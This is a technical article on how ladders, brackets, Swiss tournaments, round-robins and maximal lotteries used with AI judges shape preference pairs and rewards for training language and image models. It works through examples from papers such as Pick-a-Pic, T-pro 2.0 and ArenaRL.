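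Near-copies are a more likely problem than deliberate decoys. In a ladder, as in a bracket, they can help an unexpected candidate. Suppose a consistent judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the developer shuffles the candidates before each ladder. Suppose also that the model writes several versions of A, all with the same results against B and C.

| Versions of A | Some version of A wins | B wins | C wins |
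|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| 6 | 39% | 12.5% | 48% |

The single C benefits most, because the copies of A tend to eliminate B, the only candidate that can beat C. If the judge were guessing instead, a copy of A would win 75% of the time, because six of the eight candidates are copies of A.

Shuffling removes neither effect. Before the first match, the developer can keep just one output from each group of near-copies, but must decide how similar two outputs have to be to count as copies.

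## From match results to preference pairs

After the matches, the developer must convert the results into preference pairs for training. Eight candidates can yield between one and 28 pairs, depending on the conversion method. The method also affects which outputs benefit from the order in which candidates were compared.

### Four ways to write down the results

Every match can yield a preference pair, with the winner as the chosen output and the loser as the rejected one. Eight candidates give seven pairs, and the judge has compared the two outputs in each.

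**Pairing the champion with one loser** gives one pair per prompt, but the judge may never have compared the two outputs. In a bracket of eight, the judge compares the champion with only three of the seven losers, so a randomly picked loser has a four in seven chance of never having been compared with it.

If A beat B and B beat C, the developer infers a preference for A over C and adds that pair without having the judge compare the two.

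Candidates can be ranked by the round in which they lost. In a bracket of eight, the champion ranks first, the losing finalist second, the two losing semifinalists tie for third, and the four first-round losers tie for fifth. Each candidate counts as better than every candidate ranked below it, which gives 21 pairs. The judge decided seven of these directly, and chains of wins (A beat B, and B beat C) support another five. The other nine rely on the assumption that a candidate eliminated later is better. Some training methods turn such ranks directly into rewards.

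| Method, for 8 candidates | Pairs from a bracket | Champion chosen in | Pairs from a ladder | Champion chosen in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every match | 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 to 7 |
| Champion against one loser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judged and inferred pairs | 12 | 7 | 7 to 28 | 7 |
| Ranks by exit | 21 | 7 | 28 | 7 |

In a ladder of n candidates, the champion is the chosen output in all n − 1 matches if it entered first, and in n − k + 1 of them if it entered in place k, where k is at least 2. Suppose the first of eight candidates wins six matches and then loses to the last. If every match is recorded, the first candidate is the chosen output six times and the champion once.

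Ranking candidates by when they exit works badly for ladders, because a challenger that loses its first match exits immediately. If the first entrant wins all seven matches, the eighth entrant takes second place only because it entered last.

The number of pairs that can be inferred from a ladder depends on how often the lead changes. With eight candidates, if the first entrant wins all seven matches, no further pairs can be inferred. If every challenger wins, the results imply all 28 possible pairs. A judge that guesses at random changes the leader more often than one that always follows a true ranking, so it produces more data. When the candidates are shuffled, the random judge yields an average of 17.5 pairs per prompt, including the seven matches, and the consistent judge yields 10.6. Unless the developer gives each prompt the same total weight, the prompts with the least reliable verdicts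 get the most weight in training.

Recording every match instead of only the champion can even reverse which candidates benefit from a fixed order. In the earlier case, model A's four outputs always enter before model B's four, and the judge is guessing. B supplies 94% of the champions, but A supplies 56% of the chosen outputs in a record of every match, because early entrants play more matches. A also supplies 56% of the rejected outputs, so a method that compares chosen with rejected outputs, such as direct preference optimisation, does not push the trained model towards either A or B overall. Training on the champions alone would push it strongly towards B.

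### Pick-a-Pic, a ladder played by people

One of the largest public preference datasets for images comes from ladders. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app in which people write a prompt, see two generated images, and either pick one or declare a tie. The app keeps the preferred image on screen and replaces the rejected one with a new image, until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, the researchers also tried four images at once and two images without a tie option. Two images with ties gave the best user engagement and the best agreement between raters.

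The version used in the paper's experiments has 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users, or nearly 16 comparisons per prompt. Kirstain and colleagues used it to train PickScore, a reward model for images. For a tie, the training target is a 50% chance of each image being preferred. Each example's weight is inversely proportional to the number of examples for its prompt, so a prompt with 100 comparisons counts as much in total as a prompt with one. This keeps long ladders from dominating the training, but an image that wins 30 matches in its ladder is still the chosen image in 30 of that ladder's examples.

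An image can win many comparisons without being excellent, because the user decides when to stop. A merely acceptable image can keep winning while the user hopes for something better, but a user who sees an image they love may stop there, leaving it with a single recorded win.

Kirstain and colleagues don't describe what the app shows after a tie. The answer is probably in the released data, since Kirstain's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* lists a time, a user and two image identifiers for every example. Anyone could use these to rebuild the ladders and see which images reappear.

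*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training set of the larger second version has 959,040 comparisons and 1,029,802 distinct combinations of prompt and image. If every comparison replaced exactly one image, each ladder would have one more image than it has comparisons, so the surplus of 70,762 images would mean 70,762 ladders. *FestDPO* (2026) counts 58,960 prompts, which would give a plausible 1.2 ladders per prompt.

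*FestDPO* also counts only 851,293 pairs, probably because it leaves out the ties, which would number about 108,000. If the app had replaced both images after each tie, nearly every tie would have added an extra image. Since each prompt needs at least one ladder, the totals allow only about 12,000 extra images. So the app seems to have kept at least one image after most ties, though the totals don't show which one. As the eight-candidate examples showed, that choice can decide which image wins a ladder.

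The totals also show how often winners repeat. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) reports that users preferred 237,530 of the images at least once and never preferred the other 690,538. Each winning image has only one first win, so if both counts cover the same 851,293 pairs, the chosen image in 72% of the pairs had won before, and each winning image won 3.6 times on average.

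If the user flipped coins, 53% of the 15 matches in a 16-image ladder would produce a first-time winner. If the user followed a strict ranking and the images came in random order, 19% would. The observed share is 28%. Real ladders vary in length, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but real differences in quality could produce the repeat wins even if the user had no special attachment to the image already on screen.

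*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* drops the pairs and instead labels an image desirable if it won at least once and undesirable otherwise. In a ladder, this label depends heavily on entry order. Among 16 images, the second-best gets the undesirable label about half the time, because it loses immediately if the best image entered earlier. The better of the first two images always gets the desirable label, even if both are poor.

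Other researchers have regrouped the data by prompt. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) collects all the images for a prompt into one list and scores them with a reward model, so an image appears once however many matches it was in. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (Bai, 2025) describes a method that uses ranked lists to train the model to prefer each image to all those ranked below it. If a ranking comes from a ladder, some of these preferences are inferred.

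Pham, Nguyen and colleagues warn in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) that the app's loop of replacing images may itself bias the preferences, but they don't measure this. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The test examples came from the same app, so many of them paired an image that had already won a comparison with a new one. The accuracy could be different for two images drawn at random.

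### When inferred pairs are wrong

If the judge's verdicts follow a ranking, every inferred pair is correct. Cycles remove that guarantee. In the four-candidate voting example, the order b, a, c, d gives three judged pairs and three inferred ones:

| Pair written down | Source | What the voters prefer |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | Judged | a, by 2–1 |
| c over a | Judged | c, by 2–1 |
| d over c | Judged | d, by 2–1 |
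| c over b | Inferred | b, by 2–1 |
| d over a | Inferred | a, by 2–1 |
| d over b | Inferred | b, by 3–0 |

All three inferred pairs contradict the majority, as do 73% of the inferred pairs over all 24 entry orders for these voters. A bracket of four needs only one inference, that the champion is better than the first-round loser it didn't meet. This inference is wrong in all three possible brackets. Each candidate loses to at least one other, and the champion has beaten the two it met, so it would lose to the one it didn't meet.

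Most prompts have far fewer cycles than this example, so random errors are the main threat to their inferred pairs. The effect of these errors depends on where the judge makes them. For example, a judge might prefer A to B and B to C among three candidates whose true order is unknown.

- **If the judge is wrong 20% of the time about any pair,** A is truly better than C 73% of the time. The inferred pair is less reliable than a direct comparison, which would be right 80% of the time.
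- **If the judge is wrong 20% of the time about neighbours in the true order but never confuses the best with the worst,** A is truly better than C 96% of the time. The inferred pair is now more reliable than a typical judged one, which is right 87% of the time.

Real judges usually do better when the gap in quality between two outputs is wide, which favours inference. But a bias, such as one against long answers, may cause the same mistake at any gap.

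An inferred pair can also depend on a tie rule. Suppose the judge gives contradictory verdicts in the final of an eight-candidate bracket and a coin flip picks the champion. The final yields one judged pair and three inferred pairs, which rank the champion above the three other candidates in the losing finalist's half of the bracket. If a developer discards the judged pair as inconsistent but keeps the inferred ones, three training pairs still depend on the coin flip.

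### T-pro 2.0

*T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper on a Russian language model by the Gen-T team at T-Tech, describes using brackets and inferred pairs to collect data for a reward model. For each prompt, the developers picked several models at random and had each write an answer. They grouped the bracket by class of model, so that small models faced small models and reasoning models faced reasoning models. A large model's answer usually beats a small one's, and the developers wanted the reward model to learn finer distinctions.

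A language model that wasn't competing judged each pair in both display orders. The developers dropped any pair whose verdict changed with the order. They don't say which answer advanced after such a match, or whether they also dropped the inferences that relied on it.

They then added the inferred pairs. A bracket of n answers gives (n/2) log₂ n pairs in total, because each round adds n/2. With eight answers, the rounds add:

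```
Round 1:   4 judged
Round 2:   2 judged + 2 inferred
Final:     1 judged + 3 inferred
Total:     7 judged + 5 inferred = 12
```

To test whether the inferred pairs helped, the developers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with and without them. They measured accuracy on a Russian translation of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models.

| Category | Without inferred pairs | With inferred pairs |
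|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.467 | 0.505 |
| Focus | 0.324 | 0.453 |
| Mathematics | 0.688 | 0.704 |
| Precise instruction following | 0.350 | 0.413 |
| Safety | 0.840 | 0.860 |
| Average | 0.533 | 0.587 |

Every category improved, and nearly half of the total gain came from Focus, which tests whether a reward model identifies good, on-topic answers.

Extra data alone could explain the gain. Inference adds 71% more pairs with eight answers per bracket and 113% more with 16. The developers don't report a comparison in which both reward models trained on the same number of pairs. Such a test could replace the inferred pairs with judged pairs from more brackets or, with eight answers per bracket, keep a random seven of every 12 pairs.

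The inferred pairs also add little new information for a Bradley–Terry model. If the judged pairs place A above B and B above C, any scores that fit them already place A above C. The inferred pairs do give the champion more weight, raising its share of the chosen outputs in a bracket of eight from 3 in 7 to 7 in 12. If a bracket includes several classes of model, some inferred pairs also match a large model's answer against a small one's, the kind of easy comparison the developers had arranged the bracket to avoid. Easy pairs may still have helped, since the weaker reward model was doing badly on Focus.

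Changing the judge had nearly as large an effect. The judge behind the data in the table seems to have been Qwen3-235B, because the scores without inferred pairs match those the developers report for it elsewhere. They found that this judge consistently preferred longer answers. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average was 0.581 and the Focus score was 0.756. The inferred pairs may therefore have compensated for some of the first judge's faults, and might add less to data from a better judge.

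More pairs don't always produce a better model. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to check five public preference datasets. In four of them, it scored the chosen output above the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The researchers then combined the five datasets and removed doubtful or repetitive pairs. The new dataset was 30% smaller than the best of the originals, but models trained on it did better on key tests. A developer could screen inferred pairs in the same way, though a reward model makes mistakes too. The developer could also have the judge directly compare a random sample of the inferred pairs to see how often its verdict differs from the inferred one.

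### How uneven match counts shift the scores

A developer can also fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the results at once. A single ladder or bracket has too few results for this, because the champion has no losses and raising its score always improves the fit. Over many prompts, however, the comparisons repeatedly pair the same kinds of output, and a reward model learns to score each kind.

Suppose that A, B and C are three styles of answer. The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. As in the earlier three-candidate loop, a record that contains every match equally often gives all three the same score. Now suppose that a ladder always takes them in the order A, B, C. Over 100 prompts, the average results are:

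| Match | Times played | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | A 80, B 20 |
| A against C | 80 | C 64, A 16 |
| B against C | 20 | B 16, C 4 |

B rarely meets C, the style it usually beats, because A has usually knocked it out by then. In the best fit, each style's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which is 96 for A, 36 for B and 68 for C:

```
100 × P(A beats B) + 80 × P(A beats C) = 96
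100 × P(B beats A) + 20 × P(B beats C) = 36
 80 × P(C beats A) + 20 × P(C beats B) = 68
```

With A's score set at 0, the solution gives C a score of 0.62 and B a score of −0.76. These scores imply that C beats B 80% of the time, but the judge prefers B to C 80% of the time. A model trained on the scores would learn to write in style C, and a different fixed order would have favoured a different style. Shuffling the order for each prompt makes the three matches equally common again and restores the equal scores.

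The damage occurs because no set of scores can represent a cycle. If the judge followed the Bradley–Terry model, scores fitted to enough ladders would approach the true scores despite uneven counts, whatever the entry order, though evidence from the rarer matches would accumulate more slowly.

Education researchers have studied a related problem in adaptive comparative judgement, where teachers compare two pieces of students' work at a time and software turns the results into scores. The software uses the results so far to pair pieces that seem close in quality, since these comparisons should be the most informative. *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Pollitt, 2012) reported very high reliability for the method. *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley, 2015) used simulations to show that choosing pairs this way inflates the usual measure of reliability.

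The inflation arises because early luck affects later pairings. An essay that wins its first comparison by chance next meets another winner. If it wins again, the scoring model raises its score more because the opponent is rated as strong, although that opponent may also have been lucky. The scores end up further apart than the essays are in quality, and the spread looks like evidence that the judges can tell the essays apart.

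Brackets and ladders also pair winners with winners. A developer who judges fitted scores by their spread, or by how well they reproduce the match results they were fitted to, may therefore be too confident in them. Testing the scores on randomly drawn pairs that were not used in the fit avoids this problem.

### Which loser to reject

A developer who keeps only one pair per prompt must choose the loser as well as the winner. In T-pro 2.0's final training stage, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 100,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair.

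The pair of answers with the widest score gap may not be the most useful for training. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this on four versions of the Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They generated between five and 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained by direct preference optimisation, with the best answer as the preferred one and the worst as the rejected one. Generating more answers did not steadily improve the models, and one of the Llama models got worse as the number grew.

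They then took 200 answers per prompt and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations either side of it. These can form 21 different pairs. The researchers trained each of the four models on each kind of pair, 84 models in all, and measured how often the trained models' answers beat a reference model's, after correcting for length. The rejected answer worked best at two standard deviations below the mean, not at the very bottom. For one Llama model, the results included:

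| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 2 below the mean | 48.2% |
| Best of 200 | Worst of 200 | About 45% |
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 1 above the mean | 34.6% |

None of the 84 models did worse on this test than the model it started from, even when the pairs were poorly chosen. Pairing the best answer with the worst produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. Xiao and colleagues suspect that such easy pairs lead to overfitting. When the two answers had similar scores, the model seemed unable to learn what distinguished them.

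Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers with fewer answers choose the best of them all and reject the worst of five picked at random. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the answer two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores follow a normal distribution, it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below. The exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding both extremes.

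A knockout gives no scores, but the round in which a candidate lost says something about the gap. Suppose eight outputs have normally distributed quality, the bracket is random and the judge makes no mistakes. The champion's average lead, in standard deviations, is then:

| Rejected output | Average gap | Did the judge compare it with the champion? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing finalist | 0.8 | Yes |
| Champion's second-round opponent | 1.1 | Yes |
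| Champion's first-round opponent | 1.6 | Yes |
| Random loser | 1.6 | In 3 cases out of 7 |
| Output at the end of the longest chain | 2.3 | No |
| Worst of the eight | 2.8 | Usually not |

In the longest chain, the champion beat the losing finalist, the finalist beat a semifinalist, and that semifinalist beat its first-round opponent. The results don't show which output is worst, because it could be any of the four first-round losers.

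The judge has compared the champion directly with the losing finalist, but their average gap is even smaller than the one-standard-deviation gap that trained poorly in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Pairing the champion with the output at the end of the longest chain gives a much wider gap but depends on three verdicts forming a consistent ranking. In the voting example, the longest chain produced the pair d over b, which every voter would reject. The champion's first-round opponent is a reasonable compromise, because the gap is twice as wide as with the finalist and the judge has already compared the two. A ladder has no equivalent, since a champion that entered last has faced only one opponent. One extra comparison, between the champion and an early loser, would give a judged pair, probably with a wider gap.

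## Other formats, their cost and the models trained with them

A ladder or bracket of eight candidates takes seven matches, the fewest that can eliminate seven candidates. A developer who can run more matches can repeat the procedure, give losers another chance, or compare every pair and choose a winner from all the results. Order affects the outcome more in some of these formats than in others, and researchers have trained models with several of them.

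### Repeating the ladder

The most direct remedy is to run the ladder several times, shuffling the candidates before each run, and keep the candidate that wins most often. In the earlier example with three voters, candidate a wins in 10 of the 24 possible orders and d wins in 2. Over many runs, a would win most often.

Repeating the ladder also reduces the effect of random mistakes. Suppose again that the judge prefers the best of eight candidates to any rival 80% of the time, independently in each match, and that the other seven are equally good. A single shuffled ladder picks the best candidate 42% of the time. The most frequent winner of five shuffled ladders is the best candidate about 65% of the time. But five ladders take 35 matches, and a round-robin does about as well with 28.

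A program can run fewer matches by storing each verdict and reusing it when the same pair comes up again. If the verdicts follow a ranking, five ladders then need only about 16 different matches on average. But reusing verdicts removes the protection against random mistakes, because a wrong verdict counts in every pass.

### Giving losers another match

In **double elimination**, a candidate that loses in the main bracket moves to a second bracket, and a second loss eliminates it. The winners of the two brackets meet in a final. If the unbeaten candidate loses, the match is repeated, since each candidate then has one loss. Every candidate except the champion must lose twice, so eight candidates need 14 matches, or 15 if the final is repeated.

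If p is the chance that the best of eight candidates wins any given match, its chance of becoming champion is

```
p³ × [1 − (1 − p)²]  +  2 × p⁶ × (1 − p)  +  p⁵ × (1 − p)
```

The first term covers the case where it wins the main bracket, the second a loss in the first or second round, and the last a loss in the final of that bracket. At p = 0.8 the total is 66%, compared with 51% for an ordinary bracket. Under these assumptions, double elimination matches a round-robin with about half the comparisons.

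An ordinary bracket that takes the majority of up to three calls per match would do better, at 72% with at most 21 calls. That figure depends heavily on the calls making independent mistakes, and repeated calls on the same pair tend to make the same ones. Double elimination usually gives a candidate a new opponent after its first loss instead of repeating the same comparison.

Seeding can still change the champion in double elimination. In the four-candidate example, a wins two of the three possible brackets and b wins one, as before.

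A **Swiss tournament** keeps every candidate in for a fixed number of rounds. Each round pairs candidates with the same number of wins, and the candidate with the most wins at the end comes first. Organisers often break ties with the Buchholz score, the total number of wins by a candidate's opponents.

With eight candidates and three rounds, a Swiss tournament takes 12 matches, five more than a bracket. If the judge always picks a winner, exactly one candidate finishes unbeaten, and that candidate would also have won a bracket with the same pairings. The extra matches only rank candidates that have already lost, so a short Swiss tournament gives a fuller ranking than a bracket but is no better at finding the winner. Additional rounds can change which candidate finishes first.

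Xu and colleagues designed SWIM, their Swiss-style format, to add models to a leaderboard. It works as follows:

1. Start the ranked list with one model chosen at random.
2. Pick another model at random and compare it with a random model from the list.
3. Refit the Bradley–Terry scores, then compare the new model with the closest-scoring model it hasn't met. Repeat until it has played about log₂ of the list's length.
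4. Add the new model to the list and return to step 2.

Ranking 20 models this way takes 65 matches instead of the 190 in a full round-robin, and each match covers a whole set of instructions. The rankings agreed with human votes about as well as round-robin rankings did. The random entry order and first opponents still influence which models meet, but no model is eliminated after a loss.

SWIM is hard to use for choosing among outputs for one prompt. As in a single ladder or bracket, an unbeaten candidate would have no finite Bradley–Terry score, so a developer would need an extra rule.

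### Starting from a rough ranking

A developer can also use the first few matches to estimate quality. The method that needs the fewest matches is to compare every candidate with one fixed output, called an anchor, and rank the candidates by how well they do. With one of the eight candidates as the anchor, this takes seven matches. Entry order then has no effect, but the choice of anchor affects the ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using a different one of the models as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the models had the same place in every ranking, and pairs of rankings agreed on an average of 61% of places.

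*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an anchor to seed a bracket of eight candidates. The anchor is the model's greedy output, produced by choosing the most likely next word at each step, and the other seven candidates are random samples. The program compares each sample with the anchor, ranks all eight candidates, and pairs the first seed with the eighth, the second with the seventh, and so on. Seeding and the bracket together take 14 matches.

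Seeding mainly protects strong candidates other than the best from early elimination. If the judge makes no mistakes, the second-best candidate in a randomly drawn bracket of eight meets the best in the first round one time in seven, and in the second round two times in seven. Accurate seeding keeps the two apart until the final. If the judge errs less often when the gap in quality is wide, seeding also helps the best candidate by giving it weak opponents early.

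The seeds may be inaccurate, however, because each sample's seed comes from a single comparison with the greedy output, while the greedy output's seed comes from the average of all seven. A sample that does well against the greedy output gets an easy first opponent even if it would lose to most of the other samples. For example, if the greedy output and most samples share a fault, the few samples without it will tend to get the top seeds, whatever their other weaknesses. The seeding scores also help rank candidates that lose in the same round, so one lucky comparison can improve both a sample's seed and its final rank.

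The published pseudocode also breaks first-round ties in favor of the lower seed. It lists the higher seed first in each first-round pair, and the first candidate advances only if it scores strictly higher.

The next table compares the formats.

| Format | Matches for 8 | Matches for 64 | What can still affect the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 7 | 63 | Entry order |
| Five shuffled ladders | 35 | 315 | Entry order, but less |
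| Bracket | 7 | 63 | Seeding |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 126 or 127 | Seeding |
| Swiss, log₂ n rounds | 12 | 192 | Pairings |
| SWIM | 15 | 316 | Entry order and first opponents |
| Comparison with one anchor | 7 | 63 | Choice of anchor |
| Seeded bracket | 14 | 126 | Choice of anchor |
| Round-robin | 28 | 2,016 | How the program breaks ties for first place |

### Scoring a full round-robin

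After the judge has compared every pair, the developer can use Copeland's method, which picks the candidate with the most wins or, in a common variant, the most wins minus losses. The idea goes back to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century, as Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) note in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*.

In Wu and colleagues' translation system, a language model translated each text and then revised its translation seven times, giving eight candidates. A round-robin compared all 28 pairs, each in both display orders. This avoided favouring the latest revisions, as a ladder that took the candidates in the order they were written would have done.

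A test of the selection step used existing translations by other systems, eight per text. With Gemini-3.5-Flash as the judge, the step selected the human experts' top-rated translation for 20% of texts translated into Chinese and 36% of those translated into Russian, compared with 12.5% expected from random choice. Even a complete record of comparisons can't correct for a judge whose preferences differ from the experts'.

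A round-robin copes well with ties. On the Chinese texts, the older Gemini-2.5-Flash tied 59% of pairs, mostly because its verdict changed with the order of the candidates, while Gemini-3.5-Flash tied 14%. The two selected the top-rated translation almost equally often. Each candidate is compared with seven others, so a few ties need not determine whether it is selected.

For their final system, Wu and colleagues had eight candidates from each of two models. A round-robin of all 16 would have taken 240 judge calls. Instead, they held a round-robin within each group of eight and compared each group's winner with every candidate in the other group, which took 142 calls. If the judge is consistent, this shortcut always finds a Condorcet winner when there is one. When there isn't one, the grouping can affect the result.

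The scoring rule also affects which candidate wins. In the four-candidate example, a and b have two wins each, so they tie under Copeland's method. If the program breaks ties by taking the first candidate in the list, list order still decides the winner. Another rule averages each candidate's share of the votes across its matches. Over three matches each, b received six of nine votes, a five, c four and d three, so b wins outright.

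Bradley–Terry scores fitted to a complete record rank the candidates by the same totals. They tie a and b if the developer enters only the winner of each match, and put b first if the developer enters the votes. With a single AI judge, the developer can replace the vote share with the probability the judge assigns to each answer. When Xu and colleagues used these probabilities instead of wins and losses, the rank correlation between their 20-model ranking and human votes rose from 84.4% to 85.4%.

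Adding near-copies of an answer can change the Copeland winner. Without the copies, a and b tie. In the earlier version of the example with five copies of c, b wins outright with six wins, while d and the best copy of c have five each and a has two. No voter has changed their mind about the four original answers.

### Maximal lotteries

Another way to use the full record is to choose at random with carefully set odds. A **maximal lottery**, which the mathematician Germain Kreweras described in 1965, is a set of odds that no rival can beat on average. If p(x) is the chance of choosing candidate x, the condition for every possible rival y is

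```
sum over x of  p(x) × m(x, y)  ≥  0

m(x, y) =  1 if x beats y
          −1 if y beats x
           0 if they tie or are the same candidate
```

In the four-candidate example, the maximal lottery picks a, b and c with probability one third each and never picks d. Against a, the lottery wins when it draws c, loses when it draws b and ties when it draws a, so it wins as often as it loses. The same is true against b and c. Against d, it wins two times in three, because a and b both beat d. Linear programming finds these probabilities quickly, and the solution is unique if the record has no ties.

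A Condorcet winner wins with probability 1. Near-copies of a candidate do not change the other candidates' chances. With five versions of c, for example, the best version gets all of c's one-third chance, and a and b keep one third each. The following table compares the chances of winning under each rule, with random shuffling and random tie-breaks.

| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
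| Ladder | 42% | 25% | 25% | 8% |
| Bracket, double elimination or two-round Swiss | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Round-robin, most wins (Copeland) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Round-robin, average vote share | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The lottery gives a, b and c equal chances because they form a loop, and it excludes d, which all three voters rank below b. It requires the full record, though, and the random draw adds noise. A developer can avoid the noise by training on all three outputs, each with a third of the weight.

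### Training with five formats

Zhang and colleagues used five formats to train a language model, Qwen3-8B, to plan trips with the help of map and ticket tools. For each request, the model made eight attempts. A larger model, Qwen3-Max, compared them in pairs, looking at the reasoning as well as the final plan. The format turned the results into a ranking, and the ranking became the reward:

```
reward    = 1 − rank / (n − 1)        where the best attempt has rank 0
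advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With eight attempts, the advantages always run from +1.53 for the top-ranked attempt to −1.53 for the bottom-ranked one, in steps of 0.44. They are just as large when the attempts hardly differ as when they differ greatly, so a ranking decided by candidate order or luck still produces full-sized advantages.

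Seeding matters more when training rewards the whole ranking than it does for choosing the winner alone. If the second-best attempt meets the best in the first round, it ranks fifth at best and gets an advantage of −0.22 or lower. In a randomly drawn bracket with a perfect judge, training would therefore discourage the second-best attempt one time in seven.

The researchers tested the trained models on five kinds of request, with 50 of each. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it won against reference answers from stronger models, leaving out ties.

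| Format used in training | Matches per request | Mean win rate | Place search | Average of the other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Comparison with one anchor | 7 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded bracket | 14 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

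Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded bracket best balances performance and efficiency, since it performs nearly as well as the round-robin with half the matches. But almost all the differences between formats come from one task, searching for nearby places. On the other four tasks combined, the formats scored within 1.4 points of one another, and the seeded bracket did slightly worse than the rest.

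Search scores vary a good deal even within one format. The seeded bracket scored 66.1 on search with 16 attempts per request instead of eight. In a later experiment in *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the same method scored only 47.0, also with 16 attempts. That model had skipped an initial stage of training on worked examples, so chance alone may not explain the drop. Still, a 19-point gap within one format makes it hard to interpret the 29-point range across the five formats, which have one score each.

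The comparison also can't isolate the effect of seeding. Zhang and colleagues argue that random pairings eliminate good attempts too early, but they report no result for an ordinary bracket with random pairings. Double elimination has the same number of matches as the seeded bracket, but differs in pairings and elimination rule. They also didn't try a different anchor, which would show whether using the greedy output as the anchor favours certain kinds of attempt.

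The number of attempts may matter more than the format. The seeded bracket's mean win rate was 32.5 with eight attempts and 41.8 with 16. A bracket of 16 takes 30 matches, only two more than a round-robin of eight, which scored 32.9. With about the same number of matches, adding attempts raised the win rate more than adding comparisons per attempt. However, generating twice as many attempts takes more compute, especially when each involves many tool calls.

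The choice between comparison and separate marks also appears to matter more. Two standard methods that used separate marks scored 16.4 and 17.2, barely above the score before reinforcement learning. But their judge saw only the final plans, while the judge in the tournaments also saw the reasoning. Qwen3-Max also served as one of the two judges in the final test, so some of the tournaments' lead may come from learning its preferences.

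*ArenaFlow* reports judge calls for larger groups. With eight requests and 16 attempts at each, the seeded bracket took 240 calls and a method based on a full round-robin took 960. The model trained with the bracket scored 35.9, and the one trained with the round-robin method scored 32.2. Here too, only the bracket's judge was given the reasoning, and only the round-robin model was first trained on worked examples. The result shows that a format that needs fewer judge calls can be part of a better method, but not that the bracket ranks attempts better.

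The new method in the same paper also rewards individual steps. The judge names the steps that won each match, and steps from later rounds count for more because those candidates have already beaten others. Weighting all rounds equally lowered the mean score from 55.4 to 51.1. With this reward, seeding affects which steps the model learns from as well as which attempts rank highest.

### A ladder, a Swiss tournament and a round-robin

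*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) compares a ladder with two alternatives, but for choosing reward programs instead of responses. A reward program is code that scores the behaviour of a simulated agent, such as a character in a game. The system has a language model write ten programs, trains agents with each one and has a vision model compare recordings of the agents. The best programs then guide revisions of the others.

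The researchers compared the formats by running each one on the same recordings, which came from one game after 1 million and 10 million training steps. The labels k1 to k10 stand for the ten programs.

| | Ladder | Swiss | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches at both checkpoints | 18 | 49 | 90 |
| Total cost | $2.97 | $8.48 | $15.40 |
| Top three at 1 million steps | k1, k7, k9 | k7, k1, k5 | k7, k5, k9 |
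| Top three at 10 million steps | k5, k8, k7 | k8, k5, k1 | k8, k5, k1 |
| Programs kept as guides at 10 million steps | k5 | k8, k5 | k8, k5 |

The cost was about 17 cents per match in every format, so the number of matches explains nearly all the difference.

The ladder picked a different winner from the round-robin at both checkpoints, but neither choice was worse by the researchers' measure. At 1 million steps, all the agents failed. At 10 million steps, the agents trained with k5 and k8 both succeeded in all three test episodes. The Swiss tournament matched the round-robin exactly at the later checkpoint. At the earlier one, the Swiss tournament and the ladder each had two of the round-robin's top three programs in their own top three.

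Triantafyllidis and colleagues describe the ladder as sensitive to order. Ladders generally are, but 18 matches make only one ladder of ten at each checkpoint, so these results can't show how much the winner varies with order. The judge's inconsistency might explain the switch between k5 and k8. In other tests, the researchers ran the Swiss tournament three times on each of 18 sets of recordings. In four sets, the three runs didn't all choose the same winner, although the recordings were identical. Three of those four sets had only one episode per program, which gave the judge little evidence.

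The researchers then continued training with each format. The Swiss version ended at 10 million steps after two rounds of assessment and produced the best agents. The round-robin version was competitive but used more resources. The ladder version ran to 50 million steps and six rounds, used more resources than the Swiss version and produced weaker agents. A format that uses fewer resources per selection can therefore use more overall if poor selections prolong training.

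The later results don't show that the ladder's order caused its failure. The ladder passed on only its champion, while the other formats could pass on two or more programs, giving the next revisions more to draw on. The language model's revisions also varied from one branch to another. Triantafyllidis and colleagues note that the Swiss version's lead over the round-robin doesn't prove that the Swiss format ranked programs better, because both formats had chosen the same top three from the 10-million-step recordings.

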